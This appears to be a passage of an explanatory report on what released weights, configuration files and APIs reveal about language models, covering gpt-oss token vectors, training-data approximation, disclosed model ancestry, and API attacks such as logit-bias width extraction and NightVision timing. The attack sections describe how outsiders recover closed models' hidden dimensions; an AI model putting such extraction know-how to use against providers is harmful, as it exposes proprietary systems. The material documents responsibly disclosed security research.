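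| Training run | 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips | Learning rate and other settings |
| Post-training | "Similar CoT RL techniques as OpenAI o3", on problems from programming, mathematics and science | Algorithm, rewards and questions |
| Weights | The finished models | The base models |

The 2.1 million chip-hours would cost about $4.2 million at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for R1, but they aren't enough to determine the amount of training data. At the speed Meta reached with Llama 3, 400 trillion operations per second per chip, they would amount to 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, so a model with 5.1 billion active parameters could process 98 trillion tokens, far more than Meta reported for any Llama model. OpenAI's chips probably ran well below that speed, because mixtures of experts are harder to run efficiently,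 and some of the hours may have been used for reinforcement learning. At a quarter of the speed, the estimate would be 25 trillion tokens.

Rivals may have gained more from gpt-oss's reasoning than from its model card. OpenAI had hidden most of o1's chain of thought, but gpt-oss's is fully visible. In OpenAI's tests, the larger gpt-oss model scored 80.1% on graduate-level science questions, and the closed o4-mini scored 81.4%. Foreign developers can fine-tune their own models on gpt-oss's reasoning, as DeepSeek did when it fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on R1's. However, they could already do something similar with R1 seven months earlier.

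To assess what people might gain by misusing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI also fine-tuned it to be as dangerous as possible in biology. It found that, on most tests, at least one existing open model scored nearly as high without such tuning. OpenAI had reasoned similarly about misuse of the full GPT-2 in 2019.

### What the token vectors show

A model's first table of weights holds one vector for each token. During training, a token's vector changes when the token appears in the text. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. A token that never appears therefore ends up with a short vector, where length has its ordinary geometric meaning:

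*‖v‖ = √(v₁² + v₂² + … + v₂₈₈₀²)*

In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) used vector length to find tokens that rarely or never appeared in a model's training data. They could check the method on OLMo, the Allen Institute's open model, because its training data are public. Vector length and related measures closely tracked how often each token occurred, from the rarest to the most common.

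Lennart Finke's *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (2025) applies the idea to gpt-oss. About 936 tokens have vectors with a length of around 2, while the longest vectors for English tokens exceed 240. The tokens with short vectors probably never occurred in training. Most of them are either single bytes, including some that valid text files never contain, or slots that OpenAI reserved for later use. We can learn almost nothing about OpenAI's data from their absence, although it suggests that the measure works. One exception is token 20373, a broken sequence of bytes that may have come from mixing two ways of encoding Chinese.

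Finke notes that the short vectors could also reveal the number of training steps. If the learning rate is *η* and the strength of the decay is *λ*, an unused vector shrinks by the factor 1 − *ηλ* at each step, so after *T* steps

*‖v_T‖ = ‖v_0‖ (1 − ηλ)^T, or T ≈ ln(‖v_0‖ / ‖v_T‖) / (ηλ)*

If the starting length were 20 and *ηλ* were 0.00001, both invented values, a final length of 2 would imply about 230,000 steps. Halving *ηλ* would double the number of steps. OpenAI has published neither setting, so for now nobody can do the calculation with the real values.

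Finke also posted the analysis on the forum LessWrong, where one reader objected that it assumes weight decay and separate tables for input and output. The model card shows that the tables are separate. It lists 1.16 billion weights for input and output together, twice the 579 million in a single table of 201,088 vectors with 2,880 entries each. It remains unknown whether OpenAI applied weight decay to the input table. But Land and Bartolo point out that without decay, an unused vector would keep its starting length, which is usually small. Short vectors would still mark unused tokens, and only the estimate of training steps would fail.

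The long vectors are harder to interpret. The English tokens with the longest vectors include "accordingly", "code" and "Moreover". Finke thinks this could mean that OpenAI finished training with reinforcement learning on programming, or that words used in reasoning receive unusually large updates. Nobody has tested either idea. Among tokens in other scripts, the longest vectors belong to fragments of Abkhaz and Armenian and to Chinese phrases from gambling and pornography sites.

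Such phrases can become tokens because developers build the tokenizer separately from the model. They merge pieces of text that often appear side by side in a sample, so a slogan that spam sites repeat thousands of times may become a single token. If the developers then filter out the spam before training the model, the token stays in the vocabulary but hardly ever appears in the training data.

### What GPT-5 had seen

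GPT-5 uses the same token list as gpt-oss, so Finke could test it with the odd tokens found in gpt-oss. When he asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", it answered with a word in Malayalam, an Indian language, that apparently means "people". When asked about a token that means roughly "watch explicit videos for free", it correctly replied that the phrase was Chinese and had to do with watching something. A model receives only a token's vector, not its spelling, so it can give the token's meaning only if the token occurred in its training data.

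Finke then asked three sizes of GPT-5 and both gpt-oss models to translate the 50 Chinese tokens with the longest vectors and name the language, giving each model four tries per token. Anthropic's Claude 4, which has a different tokenizer, served as the control and always answered correctly, so the phrases were not too obscure to translate. The largest GPT-5 translated roughly a third of the tokens correctly in all four tries, but failed all four on a larger number.

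A correct answer on all four tries is good evidence that the token was in the training data. A failure is weaker evidence that it wasn't, because the token may have appeared too rarely for the model to learn it. The 50 tokens are also the most extreme cases rather than a random sample, so the results don't show how much spam got through OpenAI's filters.

The tokens that the models recognised tended to have more search hits on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. Some of the pages there were spam, and others listed phrases for moderators to block. The Spearman correlation was 0.448, where 1 means that two rankings agree perfectly and 0 that they are unrelated. OpenAI could still have collected the text elsewhere, because a phrase that is common on GitHub is probably common on other sites too. Finke calls the result weak evidence. Comparing the GitHub counts with counts from the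 rest of the web might help to show whether the text came from GitHub.

The weights made this search easier but were not necessary. OpenAI had already published the token list, and others had written about the spam in it. Anyone could have asked GPT-5 about every Chinese token, but the vectors in gpt-oss narrowed the search to a few dozen. When a LessWrong reader asked why the finding should matter, Finke replied that it shows room for better filtering. The finding is useful to someone auditing OpenAI's data, but a competitor would learn little from it about how to train a better model.

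### Vocabulary traces in the output layer

Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, studied the table at the other end of the model, which turns the last vector into a logit for each token. His method, singular value decomposition, splits the table *W* into a set of independent directions:

*W = U S Vᵀ*

The numbers in *S* give the strength of each direction, and each column of *U* shows how strongly each token is tied to one direction. Listing the tokens with the highest scores in a column shows which words the model groups together. This takes five lines of code and doesn't require running the model.

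In gpt-oss-120b, Miyashita found groups of punctuation marks, programming terms, words from technical specifications, and Chinese characters. In Gemma, a small open-weight model from Google, the strongest direction consisted of English words printed with the long "s" that went out of use around 1800, which suggests that Google trained it on many scanned old books. One of Alibaba's Qwen models had groups of words he considered too offensive to print. These groups were present before and after post-training, so they must have come from the pretraining data.

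He also gave each token a single score, the sum over all directions of its strength-weighted entries in *U*:

*WPS(token) = Σ_k S_k · |U_token,k|*

The score adds up the sizes of the coordinates in a token's output vector, so it is another measure of the vector's length. In gpt-oss-120b, reserved slots had the lowest scores, followed by Chinese lottery slogans.

Finke found such slogans among the longest vectors, which seems to contradict this, but he measured the input table. An input vector changes when its token appears, whereas training adjusts every output vector at every step and makes tokens that are almost never the right answer less likely. A slogan the model saw a few times could therefore have a long input vector and a weak output vector. Finke's test fits this explanation, since GPT-5 failed on most of the lottery phrases. It is unclear why the input vectors grew so long.

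Miyashita's broader conclusions deserve more caution. He interprets the three models as reflecting different design philosophies, but he compares a model of 117 billion parameters with two of about 2 billion and had no training data to check his interpretations against. He also suggests that Google deliberately shaped Gemma's output table, but calls this pure speculation. His method normally requires the weights, although researchers have found ways to recover part of an output layer through an API.

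### Finding substitute training data

A word list shows that certain text was in the training data, but a rival would rather have the dataset itself. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes SELECT, a method for approximating the dataset from the weights. It requires the model's weights from both before and after fine-tuning. Subtracting the earlier weights from the later ones gives the overall change that fine-tuning made. SELECT then searches a large public collection of text for documents that would push the weights in the same direction.

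If *g(x)* is the change that training on document *x* would make to the original weights *θ₀*, and *θ_f* are the final weights, SELECT looks for the set of documents *B* with the highest value of

*Σ_{x in B} g(x) · (θ_f − θ₀)*

The dot multiplies matching entries and adds the results. Suppose a model had only two weights and fine-tuning had changed them by 3 and 1. A document that pushes them by 2 and 0 scores 2 × 3 + 0 × 1 = 6. One that pushes them by 0 and 2 scores 2, and one that pushes them by −1 and 1 scores −2.

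SELECT builds the set one document at a time, keeping a running total of how the documents would push the weights. Taking the documents with the highest individual scores worked badly because they were too similar. Training does not move the weights in a straight line at a constant rate, so SELECT also repeats the comparison at artificial intermediate points between the two sets of weights. To save computation, it considers only the last layer and compresses the results. For classification tasks, the fine-tuned model supplies the labels.

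Morris and colleagues fine-tuned models on 10,000 short texts, used SELECT to choose 1,000 public documents, and trained the original model again on those documents. The table compares the results with those from training on randomly chosen documents and on the real data.

| Task | Random documents | SELECT | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, 4 topics (accuracy) | 66% | 80% | 88% |
| Encyclopedia entries, 14 types (accuracy) | 40% | 60% | 88% |
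| Film reviews, positive or negative (accuracy) | 55% | 64% | 81% |
| Web text, 3-billion-parameter Llama (perplexity) | 3.31 | 2.30 | 2.01 |
| Web text, 1-billion-parameter Llama (perplexity) | 4.15 | 2.61 | 2.15 |

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. On the news articles, SELECT closed about two-thirds of the gap between random documents and the real data. It did much worse on film reviews, where guessing would give 50%. On the smaller Llama, a far simpler method did almost as well, reaching 2.63. It picked the text that the fine-tuned model predicted best.

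SELECT can find text that trains a similar model without finding text close to the original. Morris and colleagues measured how far the chosen documents were in meaning from the real ones. For the news task, the distance fell only from 1.11 with random documents to 1.07 with SELECT. In a separate check, it was 0.685 when all the documents were real. By this measure, SELECT covered about a tenth of the distance to the original data, even though it had closed most of the gap in accuracy. SELECT did better as the share of real data in the public collection increased, so a developer that fine-tunes on public datasets reveals more about its training data.

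A competitor may be satisfied with a substitute, but Morris and colleagues tested their method under conditions far from those of a frontier model. Their largest model had 3 billion parameters, no text was longer than 64 tokens, and they did not try reinforcement learning, which now produces much of a leading model's ability. The method requires both a base model and the model trained from it, and they cite R1 and its base as a public example. OpenAI did not publish a base version of gpt-oss, as Miyashita found when he wanted to compare the two, so outsiders have no base weights to subtract from the released ones.

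### How released files expose a model's ancestry

Open-weight models come with a configuration file that software uses to load the weights. The file has to be accurate, or the model won't run, so it may reveal an origin that the developer left out of its publicity.

On 17 March 2026, the Japanese internet company Rakuten (2026) released Rakuten AI 3.0, calling it Japan's largest high-performance AI model. The government programme GENIAC had paid part of the training cost. In its English announcement, Rakuten credited only "the best from the open source community". Mynavi News' *楽天、GENIACプロジェクトの一環として開発されたAIモデル「Rakuten AI 3.0」提供開始* (2026), a report on the Japanese announcement, stated more plainly that Rakuten had started from a model made by that community, but neither the report nor the English announcement named the model.

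Less than a day later, according to the technology site Kocpc, users found the answer in the configuration file, which listed the model's type as "deepseek_v3". Rakuten's own description also listed 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, the same as DeepSeek V3. World Journal's *日最強「國產大模型」被扒全是中國代碼*, a Chinese-language news report, adds that the model's answers about disputed islands and Japanese war crimes had made some Japanese users suspicious. It also reports that Rakuten had left out DeepSeek's copyright notice, which the MIT licence requires, and added it after users complained.

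A matching configuration file proves only that two models share a design, as 01.AI's Yi and Llama did. The case against Rakuten is stronger because every published dimension matches, which was not true of Yi-34B, and because Rakuten said it had built on an existing model. Training a new model of that size would also have taken millions of chip-hours. Comparing the two sets of weights number by number would settle the question, since fine-tuning usually leaves most weights close to their old values.

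Odd tokens can give similar hints. Land and Bartolo found some of the same under-trained tokens in Rakuten's earlier 7-billion-parameter model as in those of the French company Mistral. Rakuten had disclosed the model's origin, and Nvidia's catalogue entry lists Mistral-7B as the base. But shared tokens show only that two models use the same tokenizer. EleutherAI trained GPT-J independently of GPT-2, but GPT-J has some of the same odd tokens because it uses GPT-2's tokenizer.

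Other developers have made their models' origins easy to see. Rakuten's announcement compared its model with two Japanese competitors, GPT-OSS-Swallow-120B and ABEJA-QwQ32b, whose names refer to OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's QwQ. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Sea-Lion, Singapore's flagship model, is also based on an Alibaba model.

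In September 2026, a similar dispute arose over HUMAIN M3, a model from an AI company that Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund had set up. Huxiu's *中国模型，全球底座* (2026) reports that HUMAIN advertised a "100% Saudi Model" with 428 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. Readers noticed that MiniMax M3, a recent Chinese model, had the same parameter counts, and the man who had announced the Saudi model then confirmed that HUMAIN had built it on MiniMax M3. HUMAIN had trained a smaller Arabic model from scratch a year earlier, but for the new one it needed only to post-train the Chinese model on its own data.

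These checks require public files or figures for both models, so nobody outside OpenAI can compare gpt-oss with o3 or GPT-5 this way. A company that offers a borrowed model only through an API can also withhold the configuration file, although the model's answers may still reveal where it came from.

### How much of the recipe stays hidden

R1 suggests that outsiders can learn little about a training recipe from weights. ByteDance's team could download both R1-Zero and its base model, but still had to find a suitable clipping limit by experiment. Many combinations of data, settings and training steps could produce similar weights, and the weights do not record which one the developer used.

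A foreign developer with the gpt-oss files can run the model, copy its design exactly, train on its reasoning and find traces of what OpenAI's data contained. To train an equally capable model from scratch, the developer would still have to choose the data, the learning rate, the questions and the rewards. DeepSeek's and Meta's papers would help more with these choices than OpenAI's weights would.

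Developers can learn even less about GPT-5 from the files. Finke used the shared tokenizer to show that certain phrases were in GPT-5's training data, but developers can't infer GPT-5's layer and expert counts from gpt-oss's 36 layers and 128 experts, because OpenAI may have designed the two models quite differently.

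## Recovering a closed model's dimensions through its API

The gpt-oss files do not reveal GPT-5's width, but outsiders have calculated the widths of some of OpenAI's earlier closed models from the models' answers. Two teams did this independently through the ordinary paid API in the winter of 2023–24, and OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make it harder. In 2026 a third team showed that rough estimates are still possible with much less access, though at a far higher cost.

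### Why a model's scores reveal its width

A language model produces its logits by a single multiplication. If the vocabulary has *l* tokens and the hidden dimension is *h*, the model multiplies its final vector by a table *W* with *l* rows and *h* columns:

*z(p) = W · g(p)*

Here *g(p)* is the vector of length *h* that the rest of the model computes from the prompt *p*, and *z(p)* is the resulting list of *l* logits. The list is usually much longer than the vector. The smallest version of the first Llama had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 4,096, so 4,096 numbers determined all 32,000 logits.

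Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden dimension of 2, and the rows of *W* are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). A prompt that produces the vector (3, 1) gets the logits 3, 1, 4 and 5, and one that produces (1, 2) gets 1, 2, 3 and 0. If a third prompt produces (4, 3), its logits are 4, 3, 7 and 5, which is the sum of the first two lists. Any other prompt will give a weighted sum of those two lists, because every two-dimensional vector is a weighted sum of (3, 1) and (1, 2). Someone who sees only the lists of logits can therefore conclude that the model's hidden dimension is 2.

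The same reasoning works at any size. If the logits from *n* prompts form the columns of a matrix *Q*, and the hidden vectors behind them form the columns of a matrix *H*, then

*Q = W · H, so rank(Q) ≤ h*

The rank is the largest number of columns that are not combinations of one another. It reaches *h* once there are enough varied prompts, unless the model leaves part of its width unused. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) uses this fact to measure the width of closed models.

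Computers round numbers, so no list of logits is an exact combination of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore analyzed *Q* with singular value decomposition, the technique Miyashita later used on gpt-oss. The decomposition gives each direction a strength, called its singular value, which is large for directions that come from the model and tiny for those that come from rounding. When the values are ranked from largest to smallest, the model's width is the number of values before the steepest drop.

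They demonstrated this on Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048. Each of the first 2,048 prompts added another large singular value, and after that the count stayed at 2,048 as they added more prompts. Their automatic rule, which looks for the steepest drop in the singular values, gave 2,047. They attribute the difference of one to the step that rescales the vector just before the last layer.

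The rule's estimate was within one of the true hidden dimension for five of the six open models tested. The exception was the smallest GPT-2, for which the rule gave 757 instead of 768. At its normal precision, that model uses only 757 directions, so the method correctly measured the width in use.

### What the two teams measured

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial API that gave customers the full list of logits. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens. For a given prompt, each token's log-probability is its logit minus the same constant, so the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits.

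OpenAI and Google also offered a setting called logit bias, which adds a chosen amount to a token's logit. According to OpenAI's help page, a bias of −100 usually blocks a word and a bias of 100 forces the model to use it. A customer could use the bias to push any token into the top five, read its log-probability and subtract the known bias. Repeating this across the vocabulary gave the full list.

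Most of the team worked at Google DeepMind, and one member worked at OpenAI. OpenAI approved the tests and confirmed that all five widths were correct.

| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
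| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had never confirmed the sizes of the first three models, but it had since retired them and did not object to the team publishing their widths. It asked the team not to publish the widths of the gpt-3.5-turbo models. The widths of ada and babbage were especially informative because the GPT-3 paper lists models with the same widths, along with their parameter counts (350 million and 1.3 billion) and numbers of layers.

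*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) reports the same weakness, found independently at the University of Southern California. In February 2024 the researchers collected nearly 6,000 outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo, at an estimated cost of under $1,000. The singular values dropped between the 4,600th and 4,650th. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, since developers often choose powers of two and faulty outputs can only raise the measured width. About 500 faulty outputs would explain the difference.

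The guess is less certain than the measurement. OpenAI did not always choose powers of two for its models' widths. For example, babbage-002 has a width of 1,536 and GPT-3 has a width of 12,288. A width of 4,608, or nine times 512, would fit the measured range without assuming any faulty outputs. Carlini and colleagues' unpublished figures might help to decide between 4,608 and the guess, although they tested different versions of the model.

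Finlayson and colleagues suggested that gpt-3.5-turbo used about 7 billion parameters for each token, because most known models with a hidden dimension of 4,096 have about that many. They warned that the total parameter count could be much higher if the model was a mixture of experts. Among open models, for example, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B both have a hidden dimension of 2,048, but the Qwen model is a mixture of experts and has about 25 times as many parameters.

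### How little of the model this recovers

The output layer holds a small share of a language model's weights. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama, it has 32,000 × 4,096 weights (131 million), about 2% of the total. In the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, it has 128,000 × 16,384 weights (2.1 billion), about 0.5% of the total.

Even this layer comes out scrambled. Carlini and colleagues recovered not *W* but *W · G*, where *G* is an unknown square matrix with *h* rows and *h* columns. More queries would not help, because a model with the output table *W · G* and the hidden vectors *G⁻¹ · g(p)* would give exactly the same answers:

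*(W · G) · (G⁻¹ · g(p)) = W · g(p)*

When they used the real weights to work out *G*, the recovered table matched the original almost perfectly, but an outsider does not have those weights. The scrambling also changes the directions from which Miyashita read his word groups, so his method would not work directly on a recovered table.

The method cannot recover the rest of the model. Earlier layers contain nonlinear steps, so combining two inputs no longer gives the matching combination of outputs, and counting directions gives no information about those layers. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the method to a second layer.

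A foreign developer who paid for these queries would therefore learn one number about the design and almost nothing about the training recipe, and would still have no model to run. Finlayson and colleagues also argue that knowing the width does not help a competitor improve its own model. By 2024, a developer could find a proven width for free in the files of Llama or Yi. A competitor gains far more from distillation, which means training its own model on outputs collected through the same API.

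Finlayson and colleagues thought the method was more useful for holding developers to account. Each model's outputs lie in a distinct set of directions, which serves as its signature. In their test, an output from one saved stage of a small Pythia model's training matched that stage but not the one before or after. An auditor could use these signatures to detect an unannounced update, or to catch a company selling access to an open model whose licence forbids commercial use. But a company can change the signature by fine-tuning the model slightly, so this check could easily miss a model like Rakuten's.

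### How OpenAI and Google restricted their APIs

Carlini and colleagues describe the disclosure in a blog post that shares the paper's title, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). They had the idea in 2020 but realised only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial services. They warned the affected companies in December. Google changed its API after the customary 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Anthropic did not need to change its API because it had never offered logit bias.

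OpenAI kept both features but separated them. The bias still affected which token the model chose but no longer changed the log-probabilities that the API reported, as a developer explained in *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on the company's forum. Another developer noted in *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?* that customers could now see the 20 most likely tokens instead of five. However, customers could no longer use the bias to choose which tokens they saw.

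The measurement is still possible after the change, but it takes more queries. Using logit bias alone, an outsider can find how large a boost a token needs before the model picks it, which shows how far the token's logit is below the top token's. In Carlini and colleagues' tests, the best method of this kind took 3.7 queries per logit, about 15 times the original method's 0.25.

Carlini and colleagues also considered stronger defences, each with a drawback. Removing logit bias would stop the method but take away a tool developers use to control a model's wording. Adding noise to the scores would make them less useful to everyone. A developer could also disguise the width by adding extra columns to the output table and feeding them random numbers. Carlini and colleagues did this to make the smallest GPT-2 appear 1,024 wide. An outsider who measures a closed model today cannot rule out such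 a disguise unless the developer confirms the result.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues, in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, also used the 20 log-probabilities from a single API call to find the number format in which a model computes its logits. Each format can represent only certain values, so they searched for a constant that, when added to all 20 log-probabilities, turned them into values the format allows. They found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 used 32-bit numbers for their logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit format. A competitor can learn a little from this about how OpenAI runs its models, but nothing about how it trains them.

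Since then, both companies have stopped returning log-probabilities for many of their newest models. A developer wrote in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* that OpenAI had not offered them for any reasoning model since o1-preview. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users quoted an error message about log-probabilities being unavailable for models in the GPT-5 series, though some users still got them from GPT-5.1.

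Google has changed its policy on returning log-probabilities more than once. One user reported in *Get logprobs at output token level* that an early version of the feature for Gemini 1.5 Flash hit a daily limit after three calls. In July 2025 Google announced full support on its Vertex AI service, and *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) presented the feature as a way for developers to see why Gemini had chosen a word. Customers later reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that it had stopped working for Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. Another user reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that they could not get log-probabilities from Gemini 3.6 Flash either, although the older 2.5 Flash still returned them.

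These customer reports don't establish why the companies made the later changes. Hiding a model's width was probably not the main reason, since the companies had already dealt with that in 2024. Log-probabilities also help competitors distil a model, because they show the probability the model assigned to each alternative as well as the token it produced.

### NightVision: estimating dimensions with less access

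In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (July 2026), Ellis, Wang and colleagues studied how much an outsider could learn from a more restricted API. Their method, NightVision, uses only the log-probability of the one token the model produces and the time the model takes to respond, so it doesn't need logit bias or a list of likely tokens. The team came mainly from Carnegie Mellon University and had funding from the US government.

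To estimate the width, NightVision sends the model the same prompts many times. The next token is highly uncertain for these prompts, so repeated runs return many different tokens, each with its log-probability. After enough runs, some tokens have appeared in response to a large number of the prompts. Their log-probabilities fill a table like *Q*, and the number of large singular values in that table is an estimate of *h*, provided the table has more than *h* rows and columns.

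The result is less clear than in 2024. With complete lists of logits, the singular values fall by several orders of magnitude at the true width. In NightVision's tables, the singular values decline smoothly into the rounding noise, so Ellis and colleagues have to look for the bend in the curve. They then round the estimate up to a multiple of 128, because developers usually choose such widths.

To estimate the number of layers, NightVision measures how long the model takes to read long prompts. In each layer, attention compares every token with the others, so the work grows with the square of the prompt's length *ℓ*. For a model with *L* layers, the response time *T* is roughly

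*T ≈ β L ℓ² h + α*

Ellis and colleagues find *β* and *α* by timing open models whose dimensions they know. Suppose that, after subtracting the fixed delay *α*, a known model with 32 layers takes two seconds to read a prompt and a closed model of the same width takes three. The closed model should have 48 layers. If the outsider had mistakenly halved its width, the same three seconds would imply 96 layers. The timing determines only the product of depth and width, so an error in one causes an opposite error in the other.

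The last step combines the two estimates into a total size:

*P = 2Vh + L(2 + 2a + 3b)h² + (2L + 1)h*

*V* is the size of the vocabulary. The first term counts the input and output tables, the second the weights inside the layers and the third a few small scaling factors. The ratios *a* and *b* describe the shape of each layer, and the default values are 1/4 and 3.5, which makes the bracket equal to 13. For a model with a width of 4,096, 32 layers and a vocabulary of 128,256, the formula gives

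- 2 × 128,256 × 4,096, or 1.05 billion, for the two tables
- 32 × 13 × 4,096², or 6.98 billion, for the layers
- 65 × 4,096, or 0.0003 billion, for the scaling factors

The total is 8.03 billion, the published size of Llama-3.1-8B, which has these dimensions. This match is not a test of the formula, because the default ratios come from a Llama 3 model of the same size.

The default formula does much worse on a mixture of experts, because it counts only one block of ordinary size in each layer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 36 layers, a width of 2,880 and a vocabulary of 201,088. The formula gives 5.0 billion parameters from these figures, which happens to be close to the 5.1 billion the model uses for each token. The model has 116.8 billion in total, so an outsider who measured its width and depth perfectly would still underestimate its size by a factor of 23.

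### NightVision's accuracy and cost

Ellis and colleagues tested NightVision on 32 open models with 135 million to 30 billion parameters. The table gives the average error relative to the true value.

| Test | Width | Layers | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width estimated, all 32 models | 23% | – | – |
| True width supplied, models with at least 3 billion parameters | – | About 53% | About 53% |
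| Everything estimated, larger models | About 40% | About 25% | About 65% |

NightVision found the exact width of four models and came within 10% for 12. In the hardest cases it missed by 49–64%. It did better on mixture-of-experts models, with an average error of 9%. Its average error in the number of layers was lower when it had to estimate everything, probably because that average covers a different selection of models.

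With an average error of 65%, an estimate for a model with 100 billion parameters could easily be 35 billion or 165 billion. When Ellis and colleagues supplied the true width, the estimated parameter count was off by only 14% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and 18% for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. For models below 3 billion parameters, the errors in depth and size often exceeded 100%, because processing the prompt takes up a smaller share of their response time.

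The tests were also easier than a real attempt on a closed model would be. Ellis and colleagues assumed that they knew the vocabulary, which makes little difference. But they also took the layer ratios from a list of known models where they could, and nobody outside the company has those ratios for a closed model.

NightVision needed 12 to 190 times as many tokens to estimate a model's width to within 30% as the logit-bias method would have needed, and for nine of the 32 models it never reached that accuracy. These ratios understate NightVision's disadvantage, because the logit-bias method usually gives the width exactly. A typical target required about 400 billion tokens. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, that would cost $400,000, whereas Carlini and colleagues had measured gpt-3.5-turbo's width for a few hundred dollars.

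The largest runs used 20,000 prompts with a million samples each, or 20 billion calls in total. At a thousand calls a second, these would take about 231 days, and the company might notice the traffic or replace the model in that time.

### Why the method may not work on a frontier model

Ellis and colleagues did not test NightVision on any commercial frontier model. The widest models they tested had a hidden dimension of 4,096, a quarter of the width of the largest Llama 3.1. Even their largest set of samples was too small for Llama-3.1-8B, and NightVision searched for its width between 1,655 and 3,077, well below the true value. By their theoretical estimate, which assumes that all tokens are equally likely, a model four times as wide would need nearly five times as many samples.

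The NightVision paper describes the log-probability of a single token as the least that current APIs reveal, but OpenAI and Google now withhold even that for many of their newest models. NightVision therefore could not estimate those models' widths. Response times can still be measured, but without the width they give only the product of width and depth.

Timing a commercial service is also harder than timing a model in a laboratory. Ellis and colleagues ran each open model on a single chip and answered one request at a time. They showed that measurements on one type of Nvidia chip could help interpret measurements on another, with an average error of about 50%. A frontier model may be spread across many chips that serve many customers at once, and outsiders do not know the arrangement.

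A model's design can also distort estimates based on timing. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models needed a different value of *β* because some of their layers use a form of attention whose computation does not grow with the square of the prompt's length. An outsider who did not know that a closed model used such attention would count too few layers. Researchers therefore estimate the size of current frontier models mostly from other clues, such as price and how many obscure facts a model can reproduce.

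## Estimating the size of closed models

GPT-4 was the first OpenAI model whose parameter count the company kept secret, according to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*. Outsiders can't determine a closed model's total size from a width recovered from logits or from the token vectors in gpt-oss, so they have relied on informants, prices and speeds, and most recently on quizzing models about obscure facts.

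### What informants said about GPT-4

In June 2023, three months after GPT-4's release, the programmer George Hotz said on a podcast that it was a mixture of eight models with 220 billion parameters each. Soumith Chintala, a senior engineer at Meta, wrote that he might have heard the same. In July the newsletter SemiAnalysis published a more detailed account. It described a mixture of experts with 120 layers and 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, in which every token used two experts plus about 55 billion shared parameters. OpenAI had supposedly trained the model on 13 trillion tokens, using about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days.

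These details fit together:

- 16 × 111 billion + 55 billion gives about 1.8 trillion parameters in total.
- 2 × 111 billion + 55 billion gives 277 billion active parameters.
- 6 × 277 billion × 13 trillion gives 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for training.
- 25,000 A100s running at a third of their top speed for 95 days perform about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

A careless rumour would probably not be this consistent, but someone with a few real figures could have worked out the others from the same formulas. Hotz's version has nearly the same total, 1.76 trillion parameters, but half as many experts. At least one account was therefore wrong about the design, and the total in both may have come from the same source.

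The strongest later support came from Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who said in a March 2024 keynote that OpenAI's most advanced model had about 1.8 trillion parameters. Nvidia supplied the chips, so he could have known the real number, but he may have been repeating a figure that had been public for eight months. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* puts GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and marks the figure as low-precision. Epoch calculated it from the training hardware and the length of the run. OpenAI had disclosed neither, so the estimate probably depends on the same unofficial accounts.

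OpenAI has never confirmed GPT-4's total size, number of experts or amount of training data. Its gpt-oss models are mixtures of experts, which makes it plausible that GPT-4 is one too, but they came out more than two years later.

### Price and speed

To generate a token, a company's chips must read the model's weights from memory. A busy service handles many customers at once, so even in a mixture-of-experts model, their tokens together use nearly all the weights. The time needed to read the weights limits how fast the model can answer. The company can make it faster by spreading the model over more chips, but that costs more. A model that is both fast and cheap is therefore probably small.

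Erdil (2024) applied this reasoning to the leading models of the time in an Epoch AI newsletter, *Frontier language models have become much smaller*.

| Model | Tokens per second for each user | Price per million output tokens | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Not given | $60 | 1.8 trillion, assumed |
| GPT-4 Turbo | At most about 55 | $30 | No estimate |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 100–150 | $10 | About 200 billion |
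| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About 60 | $15 | About 400 billion |

Erdil used an internal Epoch model to calculate how fast and how cheaply Nvidia's H200 chips, at $3 an hour each, could run GPT-4 and scaled-down versions of it. GPT-4o's price and speed matched those of a version about an eighth of GPT-4's size. An eighth of 1.8 trillion parameters is 225 billion, which Erdil rounded to 200 billion and said could easily be off by a factor of two.

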